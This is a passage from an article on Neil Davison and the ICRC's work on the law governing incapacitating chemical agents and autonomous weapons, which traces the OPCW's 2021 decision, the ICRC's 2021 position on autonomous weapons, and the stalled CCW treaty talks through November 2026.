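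The position is close to the concern Davison had expressed in his book. But the ICRC issued it in its own name, and Philip Spoerri, its director of international law and cooperation, presented it publicly, as UPI (2013) reported. Davison was working at the ICRC by then, but his part in drafting the position is not on record.

### The 2021 decision

States took eight more years to agree on a narrower rule. Australia, Switzerland and the United States led the effort at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the body that implements the Convention. Russia resisted. According to slides by Dando (2020), it wanted an extensive study first, with definitions of terms such as "law enforcement purposes", and then formal amendments to the treaty. The OPCW's Executive Council postponed the draft in March 2020 and recommended it a year later.

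On 1 December 2021 the treaty's members adopted the OPCW's *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021), deciding that such use is "inconsistent with law enforcement purposes". The decision keeps the law enforcement exemption but excludes this use from it. It also confirms that munitions and devices designed to harm people by releasing these chemicals are chemical weapons.

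The reasoning came largely from the OPCW's scientific advisers, who had found that these chemicals are not riot control agents and can have a very low safety margin as aerosols. States tied the rule to current science and asked the advisers to keep reviewing it, so someone who claimed to have a safer drug could try to reopen the question.

The ICRC's position is broader because it covers every toxic chemical except riot control agents, however police might deliver it, and calls for national laws against research and development. In a statement reported by LatestLY, the US State Department overstated the vote's effect by describing it as effectively ending the exemption. Police may still use tear gas, and the decision does not address other uses of the chemicals that the treaty permits.

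Law in Action's *Treating People Like Roaches* reported that the vote was 85 to 10 and noted that the opponents, including Russia, might not feel bound. The OPCW has 193 members, so fewer than half voted in favour. The OPCW (2021) listed 52 co-sponsors, not including Britain or France, though France voted for the text. TASS reported that Russia's envoy, Alexander Shulgin, objected that the decision did not specify which chemicals it covered and that there were about 10,000 such substances, many with uses in farming and medicine. He had a point about the missing list, but a list would leave out any new drug, and the Convention already judges chemicals by their purpose so that a weapon-maker cannot escape it by changing the formula.

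### Accusations since the vote

Recent disputes have been mostly about hidden programmes. The United States (2025) told the OPCW's Executive Council in July that Iran was developing "pharmaceutical based agents for offensive purposes". The State Department had reported earlier that year that China appeared to be violating the Convention through research on similar agents, according to The Washington Times (2025). Both claims are one government's assessments of its adversaries.

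FDD's *Countering Iran's Covert Chemical Weapons Program* (2026), a memo from a Washington advocacy think tank, reports allegations that Iranian forces may have used poisonous chemicals against protesters in January 2026. If investigators confirmed the use of an aerosolised incapacitating drug, Iran could not defend it as law enforcement under the 2021 decision. Investigators would first have to identify the chemical, which outsiders could not do promptly after the Moscow siege. The OPCW would be the natural body to investigate, but its resources are strained. *Chemical Security Is National Security* (Koblentz, 2026) reported in October that the United States had halted funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons.

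## Davison and the ICRC's policy on autonomous weapons and military AI

The ICRC first publicly raised concerns about autonomous weapons in 2011, according to the background paper issued with its policy position (ICRC, 2021). Davison joined the organisation that year, but this does not show that the ICRC hired him to work on autonomous weapons, and his role in its earliest work on them is uncertain.

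### From expert meetings to UN debates

The wider argument intensified in November 2012, when Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity*, a report against "killer robots". *Out of the loop*, by Schmitt and Thurnher, called it a "scathing critique" and credited it with starting a lively debate about whether such weapons were lawful. The ICRC invited several sides of that debate to its first expert meeting, in 2014. It listed talks by the roboticist Ronald Arkin on ethical restraint in lethal robots, Marco Sassòli on whether the weapons could respect the rules on attacks, and Christof Heyns on accountability.

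A second meeting, on 15 and 16 March 2016, covered weapons already in service. According to *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the ICRC's report on the meeting, the ICRC thought experience with these weapons could show where to set limits and how much human control was necessary. Davison worked for the ICRC throughout this period, but his role at the two meetings is unclear.

Davison's role is easier to trace from November 2017, when the GGE first met and the UN's disarmament office published a collection of essays to coincide with the meeting. His chapter, *Autonomous weapon systems under international humanitarian law* (Davison, 2017), appeared under the heading "A legal perspective" (United Nations, 2017). In April 2018 he wrote about the ethics of these weapons for the ICRC's blog, and the ICRC listed the post among the blog's most-read of that year. By 2020 he was leading the ICRC's contribution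 to UN debates on autonomous weapons, according to his AMLD biography.

Davison did this work with others. In June 2020, he, Vincent Boulanin, Netta Goussac and Moa Peldán Carlsson published *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint study by the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Two ICRC legal advisers, Emily Defina and Georgia Hinds, also explained the ICRC's views in public.

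### What the user does not know

After a person switches on an autonomous weapon, as the ICRC defines it, sensors measure heat, movement, shape, speed or some other signal. Software compares the readings with a "target profile", a general description such as the infrared signature of a type of tank, and a match triggers the strike. Davison wrote in his explainer that the vehicle or the victim triggers the strike, not the user. The user therefore does not know exactly what the weapon will hit, where or when.

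A weapon can meet this definition without any AI. The ICRC counts landmines as crude autonomous weapons. A drone that navigates by itself but attacks only a target its operator has picked falls outside the definition. Davison told SafeGround that autonomy is a feature that developers could, in theory, add to any weapon. That makes it harder to regulate than blinding lasers, which states could ban as a type of device.

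The legal difficulty is that distinction and proportionality require judgements about a particular attack, and the user lacks some of the information needed to make them. A commander who fires an ordinary missile has one target to judge. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) concludes that a commander who activates an autonomous weapon has to judge in advance every strike it might make, over the whole area and for as long as it stays active. If a weapon hits a civilian bus, investigators would normally start with the person who fired it, but Davison asked who could explain why an autonomous weapon had struck the bus.

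Davison did not conclude that every use of autonomous weapons is unlawful. He pointed out that armed forces already use some of them in places cleared of civilians. The weapons remain unpredictable there, but this does not endanger civilians. He worried about what would happen when armies took such weapons into towns.

### Agency, responsibility and dignity

Davison's 2018 post, which the ICRC (2018) published after a round-table with independent experts, starts from human agency. He argued that the intention of the person who activates a weapon must be closely connected to the consequences of the particular attack, and that it is not enough for people to have developed, deployed and switched on the weapon. Every autonomous weapon weakens that connection to some degree, and machine learning can weaken it further.

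Davison has related concerns about responsibility and dignity. Only people have moral responsibilities, so if nobody has deliberated about an attack, nobody has made a morally responsible decision to kill or recognised the dignity of the people who die. Davison told SafeGround that machine calculations are not equivalent to human judgement "and they never will be". Better software would not remove this objection, because it concerns what machines are.

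The argument from agency seems stronger than the one from dignity. A gunner who shells a map reference may never see the people he kills, and it is hard to say he has recognised them as individuals. But he has chosen that target and can still decide not to fire. The ICRC's 2021 paper similarly describes restraint as the human ability to hold back even when force would be lawful.

In 2018 Davison was still cautious, writing that ethical considerations could "perhaps" rule out autonomous weapons that target people, and might limit those that target objects where human lives were also at risk.

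### Human control in practice

By September 2020 most states at the UN talks accepted that people must keep some form of control over these weapons. Davison thought the harder question was what kind of control, and how much. The study with SIPRI examined this question from legal, ethical and military perspectives. It proposed three overlapping kinds of control, which Defina also set out in Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control*.

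Controls on the weapon limit what it can target, how long it operates and over what area, and provide a way to switch it off. Controls on the environment keep civilians and civilian objects out of the area. Controls on how people and machines interact let the user supervise the weapon and intervene, and require it to function predictably. Stronger controls of one kind can partly make up for weaker controls of another. Davison said the more complex the surroundings, the shorter the time and the smaller the area must be, but he doubted that anyone could set fixed limits for all circumstances.

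Defina added that the user has to exercise control during the attack, because decisions programmers made months earlier cannot replace it. She thought militaries might have to design the weapons to work at human speed.

Davison argued that commanders share this interest because they want control over their weapons' effects. This is only partly true. The ICRC itself says militaries are attracted to autonomous weapons because they attack faster, need fewer operators and keep working when an enemy jams communications. Real-time supervision gives up some of the speed, and a remote supervisor cannot intervene once jamming has cut the link.

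### The 2021 position

The ICRC had called for international limits since 2015 but had left open whether these should be law, policy standards or shared practice. On 12 May 2021 it came down in favour of new binding rules. It issued the position in its own name, though the background paper cites the study that Davison co-wrote several times. It recommended that states:

- prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons, meaning those designed or used in such a way that people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain their effects;
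- prohibit autonomous weapons designed or used to apply force against people;
- regulate all other autonomous weapons through a combination of limits on the types of target, on the duration, area and scale of use, and on the situations of use, along with requirements for human supervision and for timely intervention and deactivation.

The ICRC suggested allowing autonomous weapons to target only military objectives "by nature", such as radars, warships and tanks. A bus, by contrast, is a military objective only while it carries soldiers, and its shape does not change when it returns to civilian service. The ICRC also suggested allowing the weapons to be used only where there are no civilians or civilian objects.

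A ship's missile defence system would fall under the third recommendation. An incoming missile is a military objective by nature and has nobody on board. The crew can switch the system to autonomous mode for a short time, far from shipping lanes and civilian aircraft, and an operator can stop it. The ICRC would permit this if those conditions were binding and the crew understood how the system worked. Leaving the same system running near a busy airport would be much harder to justify.

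A sentry gun on a border is different because it targets people. In 2021 the ICRC knew of remote-controlled sentry guns that selected human targets by themselves but needed a person to authorise the shot, which keeps them outside the definition of an autonomous weapon. Commercial developers were already offering versions that could fire without authorisation, and the ICRC would ban those however reliable they were. A fence might keep civilians away, but a surrendering or wounded soldier in front of the gun could still trigger it.

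The ICRC's position on machine learning is less clear. Its test is whether people can understand and predict a weapon's effects, so a learning system might pass. In his explainer, Davison applies the first prohibition to weapons that learn their targets during use, "and perhaps machine learning-controlled autonomous weapons in general". This uncertainty is important because developers increasingly rely on machine learning to recognise targets.

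### Objections

Some states consider existing law and national measures sufficient. Everyone in the debate accepts that humanitarian law applies, and the ICRC holds that it already forbids weapons whose effects users cannot limit. But SIPRI (2023) found that how the rules apply to autonomous weapons was still unclear or disputed in some respects. The ICRC argues that binding rules would give developers and soldiers certainty, and that without them military practice may erode existing protections. This argument is stronger for the ban on targeting people than for the ban on unpredictable weapons, much of which would restate existing law. The ICRC finds it "difficult to envisage" realistic combat in which a weapon aimed at people would not pose a significant risk of violations, but it does not say that the law already prohibits all such weapons.

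Supporters also argue that autonomous weapons could spare civilians by being more precise than soldiers or by following the law better. The ICRC thinks the comparison should instead be between people who choose the specific targets of their weapons and people who do not. People who haven't chosen a specific target know less about what they will hit, and armies can use new technology to improve precision while still choosing their targets.

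That is a good answer to the claim that machines will replace human error, but it does not settle every case. A sensor that examines a vehicle a second before impact may detect something that a commander could not have known an hour earlier. Whether this outweighs the loss of human choice is partly an empirical question, and the ICRC argues from how the weapons work rather than from measured results. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons*, an advocacy paper from June 2026, added that the most technologically advanced recent conflicts had brought widespread devastation. That is a reason to distrust promises of humane weapons, but it does not show what the same wars would have been like without the technology.

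The ICRC uses a weapon's target profile to distinguish targeting people from targeting objects. A weapon that reacts to a human body targets a person, while one that reacts to the shape of a tank targets an object. This distinction is the ICRC's response to the concern that a ban on targeting people may be unworkable because a weapon aimed at a tank may also kill its crew. The ICRC cites the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines as a precedent. It also warns that weapons built to target people could reach police forces, armed groups and criminals.

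Checking compliance with the rules would be harder than defining them. The ICRC warned in 2021 that a software upgrade, or just a change of doctrine, could make a remote-controlled weapon autonomous. It gave this as a reason to act urgently, but it also means that an inspector could not tell from the outside whether a sentry gun was legal. The ICRC's appeal to existing practice may be weakening too. In 2021 it knew of no autonomous weapons in use against people except mines, but by November 2026 activists were saying that armed drones able to strike independently had appeared in some conflicts.

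### Decision-support systems

An AI decision-support system analyses data or recommends a course of action, and a person then decides whether to use force, so the ICRC excludes these systems from its definition of autonomous weapons. For example, an analyst might get a list of suspected enemy positions from such a system, check it against other intelligence and pass a target to a pilot.

In 2024 Davison contributed to a report on AI in military decision-making that the ICRC published with the Geneva Academy, a centre for the study of humanitarian law. A treaty on autonomous weapons would not cover software that only advises the people making decisions. Yet an officer who approves a hundred recommendations in an hour may have had no time to question any of them, even though the officer formally chose each target.

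Several of the ICRC's concerns about autonomous weapons also apply to AI used in decision support. Defina warned that algorithms can bias the selection of people as targets, and that image-recognition software makes mistakes no human would make. She urged extreme caution with machine learning in both decision support and weapons. In his 2023 article for the Beijing Xiangshan Forum, published by the ICRC, Davison wrote that one of the most worrying suggestions was that AI could direct decisions on the use of nuclear weapons. The ICRC also talks to technology companies and encourages them to assess how armed forces might use their products.

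### The treaty effort to December 2026

On 5 October 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, jointly urged states to conclude negotiations on new rules by 2026. Davison repeated the appeal in his article that month. He also drew a parallel with China's distinction between "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which states should prohibit, and "acceptable" ones, which they should regulate. The overlap gave him common ground in Beijing, though governments that agree on the two categories could still disagree about which weapons belong in each.

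By July 2026 the GGE had a draft report with a detailed set of proposed elements. The ICRC called them a "strong and sufficient basis" for negotiations in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), sent in August. The draft prohibited use where people could not anticipate and limit a weapon's effects as the law requires. It also required human judgement and control, and testing in realistic conditions.

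But the later text contained no ban on targeting people, and it dropped the December 2025 text's restriction to military objectives by nature. The ICRC asked for both the ban and the restriction. It proposed prohibiting weapons that are triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person or whose target profile represents people. It was willing to start negotiations without these additions and seek them later, which was risky because one state can block a change in that forum.

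Guterres and Spoljaric renewed their appeal on 25 August, warning that "the risks have intensified", according to the Associated Press' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* (2026). They now wanted states to decide, by the original deadline for finishing a treaty, to negotiate one in 2027.

The Review Conference did not take even that decision. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed opening negotiations, and halfway through the week Stop Killer Robots published its count of supporters in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) described how the proposal shrank in closed meetings. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday 21 November, the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly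 objected to both parts, and by 3:30 a.m. they had been removed.

States agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling its legal status. Løvold's publisher, Lex International, campaigns for a treaty, but ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) confirms that states agreed to two more years of discussion, until 2028, and made no commitment to binding rules. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" while conceding that people could see the glass as half empty. The ICRC (2026) regretted that states had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding instrument.

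Others spoke publicly for the ICRC that autumn. Laurent Gisel delivered its *Statement to the UN General Assembly's First Committee* (2026) in October. On 24 November, Spoljaric told the UN Security Council that no weapon or technology should put the conduct of hostilities beyond human control, as the ICRC (2026) reported. The August working paper does not name its drafters, so it is unknown how much Davison contributed to the year's work.

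Davison's explainer had allowed for either a new CCW protocol or another binding instrument. Løvold thinks states that want a treaty will now have to pursue it outside the CCW. The landmine ban, a separate treaty from the CCW, is a precedent. Russia and the United States could not veto a text negotiated outside the CCW, but they could refuse to join, and the rules would then not bind two of the countries developing these weapons.
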